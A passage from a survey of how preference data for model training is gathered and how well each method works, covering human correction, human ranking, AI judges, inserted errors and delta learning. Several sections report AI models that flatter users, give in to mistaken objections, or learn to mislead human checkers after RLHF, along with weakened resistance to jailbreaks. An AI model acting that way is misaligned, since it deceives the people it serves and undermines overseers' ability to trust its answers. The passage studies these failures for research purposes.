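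When Llama 3 used tools such as a search engine, annotators compared two possible messages at each step of the conversation. If both had major problems, the annotators edited one and continued the conversation from the edited message. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to correct. It is unclear how much of this annotation Meta collected. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training data, cites about 1.4 million human comparisons for the earlier Llama 2 but only general statements for Llama 3. The edits were also only one of many parts of the training, so the quality of the finished model is poor evidence of what they contributed.

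NVIDIA's data are open and much better documented. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided correction into two jobs. Three to five annotators first read each answer and wrote up to ten sentences on how helpful it was and why. A separate group then edited answers according to that feedback. Answers were not edited if most annotators found them perfect, or if they were so poor that an editor would have had to start again. The dataset contains written feedback on 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461.

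Early in the project, many editors made the changes they personally thought were needed instead of following the feedback. These edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, whereas good edits lengthened them by about 32. Wang and colleagues suspect that deleting text was less work than writing it. They had the faulty edits redone, then used 3,274 of the faulty versions as rejected answers and the good edits of the same texts as the chosen ones. Human correction can therefore introduce the kind of shallow habit that Yu and colleagues hoped it would exclude.

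In HelpSteer3, unlike in RLHF-V, Wang and colleagues used the corrections to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits, then ran both on a third model's answers. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by an AI judge, this raised Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger starting model rose from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain close to the margin of error. With many drafts and many rounds of feedback per request, that model reached 92.7. When people compared answers to 44 prompts, they judged the edited answers better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

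The project also tested whether an editing model does better when told what is wrong. With the strong starting model, an editing model that saw feedback scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, while one trained on the same edits without feedback scored 84.5. On an easier benchmark, the model with feedback scored lower (64.4 against 67.4), so feedback may help mainly when errors are hard to find.

### HelpSteer3-Preference and open human ranking

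The same project produced HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the larger recent collections of human rankings, with 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 models. About 46% of the pairs respond to general requests, and the rest cover science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions ranked the answers. For each pair, annotators chose the better answer, rated the difference from "slightly better" to "much better", and explained their choice in one or two sentences. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

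Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on HelpSteer3-Preference and on other data sets. On RM-Bench, where one answer often contains a small planted error, the best model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference picked the right answer 82.4% of the time. Training on the older HelpSteer2-Preference gave 77.3%, and training on two collections that mix human and AI labels gave 76.3% and 73.6%.

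The reward model with the best score was trained only on the 8,063 pairs in languages other than English. More human rankings did not automatically make a better reward model, since one trained on all the data scored 78.5%, barely above one trained on the older data set, which has less than a quarter as many pairs. The team then used the reward model trained on the English pairs to raise Llama 3.3 70B's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 80.7 with a reward model trained on the older data.

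Wang and colleagues defend the cost of hiring specialists partly by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them in 2025 despite having the strongest models. This shows that the companies thought human data was worth paying for, but it doesn't show for which tasks. Wang and colleagues also say they know of no evidence on how well an AI model acting as a specialist compares with a real one.

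### What goes wrong with human labels

Three members of Yeh and colleagues' laboratory relabelled 160 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They could also choose "both are good" or "both are bad", options that the original annotators had lacked. The majority preferred the answer that the original annotator had rejected in a quarter of the pairs, and judged both answers bad in another quarter.

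With 160 pairs, each of those figures could be off by about seven points. The new labels aren't fully reliable either, since the three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, if half of the pairs have a doubtful label, a policy trained on them receives a good deal of contradictory feedback.

Yeh and colleagues traced the problems to six sources:

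- **Plain mistakes.** A user asked for other ideas for a date, and the chosen answer went on about board games while the rejected one suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.
- **Subjective questions.** Which sights to visit in San Diego depends on the visitor, about whom the annotator knows nothing.
- **Different criteria.** Some people value a direct answer, others a question that clarifies the request.
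- **Different thresholds.** Annotators see the same flaw but disagree about how serious it is.
- **Harmful advice in both answers.** A user planned to rob a neighbour, and both answers helped.
- **Errors or irrelevance in both answers.** Neither answer deals with what the user said.

Plain mistakes explained only 2% of the cases in which the three relabellers disagreed. The last two sources together accounted for 75% of the pairs judged "both bad". An annotator who has to pick a winner in such a pair can only choose at random or by some trivial detail. Correction has a clear advantage here, because an annotator who may edit can turn a bad pair into a useful one.

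More troubling, raters can be consistent and still reward the wrong thing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed Anthropic's comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. People also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken belief over a correct one. Training on such labels makes a model sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear.

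OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

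A user rates one answer to their own question and has a personal stake in being told they are right, whereas a paid annotator usually compares answers in someone else's conversation. The episode is therefore better evidence against uncontrolled user ratings than against human labels in general. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its tests with users looked good.

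Length can also mislead a reward model. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the reward model trained on the English pairs picked a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. Accuracy fell less for the model trained on the other languages, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different companies supplied the annotators for the two sets, and the prompts also differed, so the cause of the difference between the models is uncertain.

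Annotators may also use AI to produce labels that are supposed to be human. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers they hired to summarise texts had used a language model to do it. If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better, the developer pays for a human label but gets an AI one, without knowing which model produced it or what instructions it had. Annotators are probably more tempted to use a chatbot when writing feedback or editing answers than when picking a winner, which takes one click. Wang and colleagues report that the two annotation companies took measures to enforce the ban on language models in both HelpSteer3 collections, but they don't estimate how many annotators broke it.

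Some tasks are too hard for human raters to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading-comprehension and programming questions. After training on human feedback, the model was no more accurate, but people were 24 percentage points more likely to accept its wrong answers in reading comprehension and 18 points more likely in programming.

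The programming pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference may show a milder form of the problem. The annotators had worked as software engineers, but a reward model trained only on their rankings of these pairs picked the correct program just 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench, a test of judging correctness where guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. That is plausible, but annotators may also have found it easier to judge comments than to find bugs.

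### Experts, written reasons and several raters

Supporters of human labels say that much of the labels' bad reputation comes from early data sets with few quality controls. The later HelpSteer projects required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of whether reward models can tell good answers from very good ones. Models trained on Anthropic's data or on two other early human-labelled sets got no more than 60% right, while the same starting model trained on the more carefully collected HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The test is not a purely human standard, because part of it relies on GPT-4 to decide which answer is correct.

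Asking several people about each pair exposes doubtful labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators ranked each pair, and their initial agreement on which response was better and by how much was low, with a kappa of 0.489. The team kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping a further 22% that showed no overall preference raised it to 0.878.

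Those later figures need careful interpretation because discarding the ratings that differ raises agreement among the rest, even if the discarded rater was the only one to notice a bug. The filter removes careless ratings, but it also removes pairs on which reasonable people want different things. The 0.89 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference comes from a similar procedure, so it is not comparable with the 0.46 that Yeh and colleagues found without such filtering.

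Raters who grade how strongly they prefer a response provide more information than raters who only choose one. Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward model's usual loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, rated 1, 2 or 3, so a pair rated "much better" counts three times as much as one rated "slightly better". This raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 91.5% to 92.7%.

A model trained to write out a human reason before naming the winner scored 88.1%, against 90.0% for a model of the same design that named only the winner. Written reasons are still useful for checking the data, since a reader can see whether an annotator preferred an answer for its accuracy or for its headings. Asking annotators for reasons may also discourage careless clicking, although this experiment did not test that.

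AI models can also help find human mistakes. Yeh and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which several reward models each scored the human-labelled pairs. Where the models' scores contradicted the human label, the label was often wrong, and models trained on the cleaned data outperformed those trained on the original. This method catches slips well enough, but it is less suited to catching biases that the reward models have learned from human labels, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, because the models' scores will then match the annotators' labels.

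## The case for pairs built by making a good answer worse

A developer can build a preference pair by taking an answer they already trust and adding a fault to it. The altered copy is worse by design, so nobody has to decide which answer is better, as in ranking, or find a mistake, as in correction. The developer also chooses the fault, as with the number swap in the cups example.

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) add a reason specific to images. Two sampled descriptions of a photo may both be wrong, and a model that learns to prefer one of them may still not learn which descriptions fit the photo. If the chosen answer is a trusted reference, every pair contains a description that does fit. They acknowledge that human correction also solves this problem with strong results, but object to its cost.

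### POVID: inserted errors and noisy images

Zhou and colleagues built the POVID data set from 17,000 examples drawn at random from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which LLaVA's developers had used to fine-tune the model. They used the original answers as the chosen answers. They then gave GPT-4V each image, question and answer, and asked it to write a version of the answer that kept the main meaning but was wrong about the image.

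For image descriptions, the instructions suggest adding an object that often appears in such scenes but is missing from this one, changing a number or a relation between objects, or changing an attribute such as colour. One original description has two men in a small boat, one watching a television. GPT-4V gave them fishing poles, seated the man who had been standing and had both men watch the television. For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V alters a step and changes the conclusion only if the new step requires it, so a rejected answer can reach the right conclusion for a wrong reason.

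These errors are GPT-4V's inventions, so the method has a second step that draws out errors from the model in training, LLaVA-1.5. It mixes random noise into the image:

$$x_k = \sqrt{a_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_k}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks with each noise step $k$. Zhou and colleagues use 500 steps and aim for an image that people can still recognise easily. The noise makes the model rely more on which things usually occur together. In their example, the photo shows a knife and a plate, and the text so far ends with "knife and". With a moderate amount of noise, "fork" becomes a likelier next word than "plate". With too much noise, the top guess becomes "pixel".

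At each position in this second rejected answer, the model gets the noisy image and the correct preceding words from the reference, and the procedure records its most probable next word. Most of the text therefore matches the reference. The model's errors change as it learns, so the procedure generates these answers during training. The model first trains on GPT-4V's errors for three passes, then makes one more pass in which each reference answer is paired with both kinds of rejected answer.

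### Bias-driven hallucination sampling

Amirloo and colleagues tried the noise step and found that no single noise setting suited every image. They also found that guessing word by word sometimes produced nonsense, because the procedure could replace half of a phrase like "traffic light" and keep the other half. A model is unlikely to write such nonsense anyway, so it learns little from training against it.

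Their own method, bias-driven hallucination sampling, also makes the model guess, but it hides the image instead of blurring it and has the model write longer stretches of text:

1. The model encodes a photo as a long row of vectors, which it consults as it writes. The procedure hides each vector with a probability of 99%, so about one in a hundred stays available.
2. The procedure cuts every sentence of the reference answer at a random point and keeps the first part.
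3. The model completes each sentence up to the next full stop. It always continues from the original text, so an error in one sentence doesn't carry over into the next.
4. A small language model that measures similarity in meaning compares the result with the reference. If the similarity is above 0.97 (identical texts score 1), the procedure discards the result and tries again with new cuts and a new selection of hidden vectors. After five attempts it lets the model write a whole answer without the reference, with the image still mostly hidden.

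If the sentence "There are three cups on the table" is cut after "There are", a model with almost no view of the photo might continue with "two cups and a teapot on the table". The new sentence is fluent and matches the style of the original, but it contains an error the model made itself. In short answers that begin with "yes" or "no", the rest of the sentence often follows from that first word, so the procedure swaps the word for its opposite half of the time.

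Amirloo and colleagues found that hiding about 99% of the image vectors worked best. They suspect this is because LLaVA 1.6, the model they trained, stores much of the image several times over. In one example, the model correctly named a parking meter when it had the full photo, but invented other things as they hid more of the image. When given noisy images instead, it tended to remark on the blur, so its answers were less useful as examples of hallucination.

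The method needs only the small similarity model and the existing fine-tuning answers, without annotators or a stronger model such as GPT-4V. In the team's own tests, it matched or beat the larger POVID set on most benchmarks.

### Leaving out a requirement

For a text model, a developer can hide part of the request instead of a photo. In Lambert's goldfish example, the model wrote the rejected poem from a prompt that left out the letter condition.

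Lambert stresses that the stored prompt must include the letter condition. The rejected poem is then worse because it ignores part of the request. Otherwise, the pair would teach the model to prefer sentences starting with g in any poem about a goldfish, even when the user hadn't asked for them. A script can also check both poems, in case the model met the condition by accident or failed to meet it when asked.

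Lambert remarks that the poem written without the condition was also lower in quality, so the two poems differ in more than their first letters.

### Delta learning

All of these methods need a good answer to start from, but Geng and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve from pairs in which neither answer is better than its own answers, as long as the chosen one is better than the rejected one. If so, training the model to imitate the chosen answers should have no effect or make it worse, while preference training should lead it to write better answers than the chosen ones.

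The experiment with bold headings fits this description. Training on the pairs made the model use far more than the three headings in the chosen answers, while training it to imitate those answers made it use fewer headings than before. Imitation did increase the number when the examples had more headings than the model already used. Imitating answers with nine headings raised its output from 5.9 headings to 24.6.

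A second experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered the same 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, so no chosen answer could be better than what it already produced. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but all three results are in the expected direction.

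The main test used Tülu 3, an open model. To build its preference data, its developers had models as large as 72 billion parameters answer about 271,000 prompts, then had GPT-4o score the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, with no judge.

| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
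| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (wrote the rejected answers) | 45.8 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (wrote the chosen answers) | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B before preference training | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| After training on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| After training on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

The two finished models score about the same. Without AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark with by far the largest gain, both score 66.1.

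However, the Qwen 3B model is weak only on average. It was twice as good at mathematics (MATH) as the model it helped to train, so the gain there may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, provides clearer evidence. Qwen 3B scored only 64.0 on it, yet the model it helped to train improved from 71.3 to 78.6.

### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues next built 21 data sets, one for every pairing of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Larger score gaps between chosen and rejected answers gave better results up to a gap of about 0.55 points, then the results levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. Once they came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better chosen answers added little.

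Two of the 21 pairings harmed the model being trained. Both used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones, with rejected answers from the 32B model in one pairing and the 14B model in the other. The probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, training against the rejected one also suppresses good behaviour. A rejected answer can therefore be too good to train against, even if it is worse than the chosen one.

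The rule of preferring the larger model's answer is also sometimes wrong. GPT-4o's labels differed from the rule's on 19.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, yet training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule's labels.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that labels each input yes or no. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it labels an input yes if the input lies on the side it points toward. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°. A student model is trained to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a weaker teacher. When the teachers give the same label, the two cancel, so the student learns only from inputs they label differently. On average,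 each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions.

Suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, which puts them at 54° and 72° from the correct direction. The difference between them then has a component of cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.28 along the correct direction. That component is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which can do harm if they resemble the student's own. Training helps if

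$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle > 0$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles for the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student, and $e_c$, $e_r$ and $e_0$ are the parts of their directions (scaled to length 1) at right angles to the correct one. The angle brackets measure how far the student's errors overlap with the difference between the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors hardly overlap, so the second term is usually close to zero. For an 80% accurate student and these two teachers, Geng and colleagues calculate that more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

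The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the three models' errors don't overlap, the student in this example can reach about 80.2% at best. The assumption of random errors is also doubtful for language models, which are trained on much of the same text and probably share many mistakes.

### Olmo 3 and the Qwen3 pairs

The research institute Ai2 adopted delta learning for its open Olmo 3 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DPO data for the 7B Instruct model contain 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 are longer conversations.

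Ai2 used constructed pairs alongside pairs ranked by an AI judge. Its report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says the two kinds improved different benchmarks and worked best together. Ai2 also applied some of the thinking behind constructed pairs to the ranked ones, deliberately lowering the quality of their rejected answers. Those ranked pairs clearly outperformed the preference data for the previous Olmo.

Olmo 3's developer had access to a judge and still found pairs made without one worth including. This doesn't show whether weak teachers are enough, because Qwen3-32B is more than four times the size of the model it helped to train.

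### If the reference answer is wrong

Zhou and colleagues do not report checking the reference answers that POVID treats as correct. If a reference answer lists two cups in a photo that shows three, and GPT-4V changes "two" to "three", training on the pair teaches the model to prefer the wrong count.

How often this happens is unknown. Amirloo and colleagues found a related problem in POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in photos. They reviewed 100 cases in which a model had lost points, and the official answer was wrong or disputable in as many as 20. The overall rate must be lower, because faulty official answers are more common among the cases where the model disagreed with them.

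Supporters can reply that most errors in a reference do little damage. The spoiled copy usually contains the same error, and DPO learns mainly from what differs between the two answers, so an error matters only when the edit happens to correct it. Delta learning also worked even though GPT-4o disagreed with a fifth of its labels. Training can probably tolerate scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. If a reference set regularly undercounts objects, edits that raise the number will regularly make the answer more accurate, and the better answer will be labelled as the worse one.

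### Invented errors and real ones

A model that never hallucinates fishing poles gains little from learning to avoid them. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this objection by asking GPT-4V for objects that tend to occur together, a known source of hallucinations, and by adding the noise step. Bias-driven hallucination sampling goes further because the model being trained generates every error itself.

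Even so, the model writes those errors with almost no view of the photo, so they may differ from the errors it makes when the photo is visible. Hiding the image brings out the model's tendency to fill gaps with whatever is usual, such as a fork beside a knife. It seems less suited to errors like counting two cups when the photo shows three. A person's correction of the model's normal output is the more direct remedy for those.

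### A direction without a stopping point

The bold headings show the risk most plainly: Geng and colleagues report that the trained model turned nearly every single word into a heading.

The logistic regression example has the same weakness. Its student improves at first, then gets worse, because the teachers' errors accumulate along with the useful signal. With the figures used above, endless training would bring it down from 80% to about 57%, below both teachers. The theorem sets a number of training steps for this reason. In practice, developers compare several versions of the model on separate test questions and keep the best, which works only for faults that the tests measure.

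Some faults can also be reduced only so far. At best, every sentence of a poem starts with g, or a description contains no invented objects. But a model can also invent fewer objects by saying less. In the boat example, GPT-4V's additions made the rejected description a fifth longer than the original, so the pair also favours brevity. This doesn't seem to have been the main effect of training, since Amirloo and colleagues found that a model trained on POVID named more of the objects in a photo than before.

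### What else separates the two answers

Supporters of this method say that the two answers in a pair differ by one chosen fault. Changing a number in a good answer comes close to that, but delta learning doesn't, because a different model writes each answer and the answers can differ in any way the models do.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much such differences give away. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers with some feature, such as bold text, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. Someone who looks only at that feature can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

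$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that picks the answer with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, will pick the larger model's answer 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. With many models and a judge, each model's style appears in both preferred and rejected answers, so its effects partly cancel.

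Length and formatting were strong clues to which answer was the chosen one. In pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in an existing data set built from many models and a judge. Answers in pairs from two Olmo 2 models were almost equal in length, but a simple classifier that saw only the formatting of answers to maths questions scored the chosen answer higher 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so 100% of the time.

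Models trained on such pairs also did worse. Curci and colleagues made new versions of the judged data set, in each of which a single pair of models rewrote all the answers. Training on the original data raised a 1B Olmo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the rewritten versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models also did better with the judged data. When the team drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of four trained models improved more than with single pairs, though much less than with the judged data. The team did not retrain the models without the formatting clues, so the link between the clues and the poor results remains an inference.

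This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data for both Tülu 3 and a 7B Olmo 2 model. The two teams trained different models, on answers from different Qwen generations. Length may explain part of the gap. In Geng and colleagues' best data set, the rejected answers were slightly longer on average, so the model couldn't succeed just by writing more. But the Olmo 2 pairs had no length clue either, and they still gave poor results. Until somebody trains the same model on both kinds of data, the match with Tülu 3 is best read as proof that delta learning can work, but not that it usually will.

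The trained model also picks up differences in behaviour between the two models that generated the pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to manipulate into giving unsafe answers than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu 3 on pairs from these two models lowered its average resistance to such attempts from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered it, to 79.1, so the training prompts probably account for much of the drop.

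Blank and colleagues found a larger effect in Olmo 3. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models gave in. The models gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs gave 0.6%. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase.

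Nothing visible in the data explains why the trained model wrongly gives in to users. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and none of their chosen answers wrongly gives in. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model learned that difference from answers about other things. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect.

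A developer can at least anticipate this by testing both teachers before training. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the result. Such testing takes little effort, but it protects only against the traits the developer thought to test.

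## Which source trains the better model

The fullest direct comparison of the three sources dates from 2024. Amirloo and colleagues used standard DPO to train LLaVA 1.6-7B, a vision-language model that newer systems have long since overtaken, on 5,000 random pairs from each of three data sets. GPT-4V graded the answers in VLFeedback and inserted errors into reference answers in POVID, while people corrected the answers in RLHF-V.

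Four benchmarks show most of the differences. A higher score is better on all of them.

- POPE asks yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a photo.
- MMHal-Bench-V has GPT-4o look at the photo and score answers for hallucination.
- LLaVA-Bench scores free-form answers for helpfulness.
- MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning.

| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
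| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 pairs | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 39.72 |
| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 |
| POVID, all 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 |
| RLHF-V, all 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 |

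With 5,000 pairs from each source, human correction ranks first on MMHal-Bench-V and last on the other three benchmarks, with a drop of nearly nine points on LLaVA-Bench. This may be partly because the model learned to say less. When it described photos, it named 64.7% of the objects known to be in them, compared with 68.1% before training and 71.8% after training on POVID.

Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one source is better. Amirloo and colleagues tried many training settings for each method and reported the best result. The untrained model scored 80.85 on LLaVA-Bench in this comparison but 78.96 in another experiment in the same paper. VLFeedback's 1.2-point lead over POVID on that benchmark is smaller than this 1.89-point difference, but the drop after training on RLHF-V is far larger.

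### What changes at full size

The ranking changes when models train on each full data set. VLFeedback's score on LLaVA-Bench rises to 90.55, above the 88.35 of the 34-billion-parameter model in the same family without preference training, but on POPE it falls from second place to last. POVID drops below the baseline on LLaVA-Bench. VLFeedback gains 9.7 points on that benchmark with all its pairs but only 2.3 with 5,000, so most of its lead comes from having more data. That still counts somewhat in favour of AI judges, because they make it practical to label 80,000 examples.

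None of the six runs improved the model's MM-Vet score. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the data sets lack the specialised knowledge a model this strong would need to do better.

Zhou and colleagues, who created POVID, had earlier found a much clearer advantage for it. They trained the older LLaVA 1.5-7B on four data sets, and POVID came first on all eight benchmarks. On LLaVA-Bench it scored 68.7, against 65.4 for RLHF-V, 63.7 for the human rankings in LLaVA-RLHF, 63.4 for the untrained model and 62.1 for VLFeedback.

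That comparison did not match the data sets for size, and only POVID had the extra training stage with noisy images. Zhou and colleagues also report results without that stage, which allow a fairer comparison. POVID then no longer leads RLHF-V on POPE (86.04 against 86.20), and VLFeedback is slightly ahead on MM-Vet. POVID still leads on LLaVA-Bench, with 67.5, and still invents objects least often, in 39.6% of its descriptions against 44.6% for RLHF-V. These results need some caution because the row for the untrained model repeats, on four benchmarks, VLFeedback's scores from the main comparison, probably through a copying mistake.

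The team had no stake in how the three rival data sets ranked against each other, so its comparison of them is useful. Training on human corrections (RLHF-V) beat training on human rankings on seven of the eight benchmarks, even though RLHF-V is the smaller set.

RLHF-V also raised LLaVA 1.5's score on LLaVA-Bench by two points but lowered LLaVA 1.6's by nearly nine. The corrected answers came from Muffin and other models of its time. They may have been good enough to help the weaker model while pulling the stronger one down towards their own level of detail. If so, the drop reflects the models that wrote the answers more than the value of human correction.

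### Changing only the rejected answers

Comparing whole data sets can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the data sets differ in too many other ways. Amirloo and colleagues therefore kept the prompts and chosen answers and replaced only the rejected answers. The chosen answers in the first two rows below are ones that GPT-4V ranked highest in VLFeedback, and those in the other three are POVID's reference answers. Each row has 5,000 examples.

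| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLFeedback: lower-ranked answers | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 |
| VLFeedback: chosen answers corrupted by GPT-4 | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
| POVID: references corrupted by GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 |
| POVID: hallucination sampling before training | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 43.40 |
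| POVID: hallucination sampling during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 43.12 |

Corrupted answers raised VLFeedback's MMHal-Bench-V score to 3.33, matching the human corrections in RLHF-V, and also raised its LLaVA-Bench score. This suggests that a model can hallucinate less without becoming less helpful, and without manual correction. However, its MM-Vet score fell by five points.

The corruptions had to be believable, so the team told GPT-4 to add errors that a person could spot only by looking at the photo. The trained model did worse when the team replaced GPT-4 with a weaker model or left obvious marks in the text.

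This experiment still relies partly on an AI judge, since GPT-4V had picked the chosen answers. The capability of the model that wrote those answers made little difference. In two further runs, the team took all the chosen answers from a single model, either GPT-4V or LLaVA 1.5-7B, which is weaker than the model being trained. LLaVA 1.5's answers gave slightly better results, with a LLaVA-Bench score of 88.64 against 86.77 for GPT-4V's. This fits poorly with the paper's summary, which attributes VLFeedback's success partly to learning from strong answers.

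Bias-driven hallucination sampling, in which the model writes its own rejected answers with the photo almost entirely hidden, beat GPT-4V's inserted errors by more than four points on LLaVA-Bench. The trained model also named more of the objects in a photo (75.6% against 71.8%). On MMHal-Bench-V, however, preparing all the rejected answers in advance left the model no better than the baseline. Generating them during training raised the score to 2.99, which suggests that it helps to update the rejected answers as the model's errors change.

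When Amirloo and colleagues added POVID's image noise to the 5,000 POVID pairs, the model's score fell from 81.89 to 80.15 on LLaVA-Bench and from 2.93 to 2.64 on MMHal-Bench-V, although Zhou and colleagues had found that the noise helped LLaVA 1.5.

### The same prompts with an AI judge

Another, less-noticed experiment in the paper bears more directly on the choice between sources. Amirloo and colleagues kept the prompts and photos from RLHF-V and POVID but discarded the answers. LLaVA 1.6-7B wrote new pairs of answers as it trained, and a 34-billion-parameter model from the same family judged them.

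| Prompts and photos | Source of the pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF-V | Human correction | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 |
| RLHF-V | AI judge, model's own answers | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 |
| POVID | GPT-4V's inserted errors | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 |
| POVID | AI judge, model's own answers | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 |

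On the RLHF-V prompts, the model trained on the AI judge's labels scored as well on MMHal-Bench-V as the one trained on human corrections, and it avoided most of the loss in helpfulness. So the best hallucination score in the matched comparison may be due as much to RLHF-V's prompts and photos as to the human corrections. On the POVID prompts, the model trained on inserted errors did better on both hallucination tests, and the one trained on the AI judge's labels did better on the other two tests.

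The comparison is still unfair to human correction. The judge ranked the trained model's own current answers, while the annotators had corrected other models' answers. RLHF-V originally trained Muffin on corrections of Muffin's own mistakes, but nobody did the same for LLaVA 1.6.

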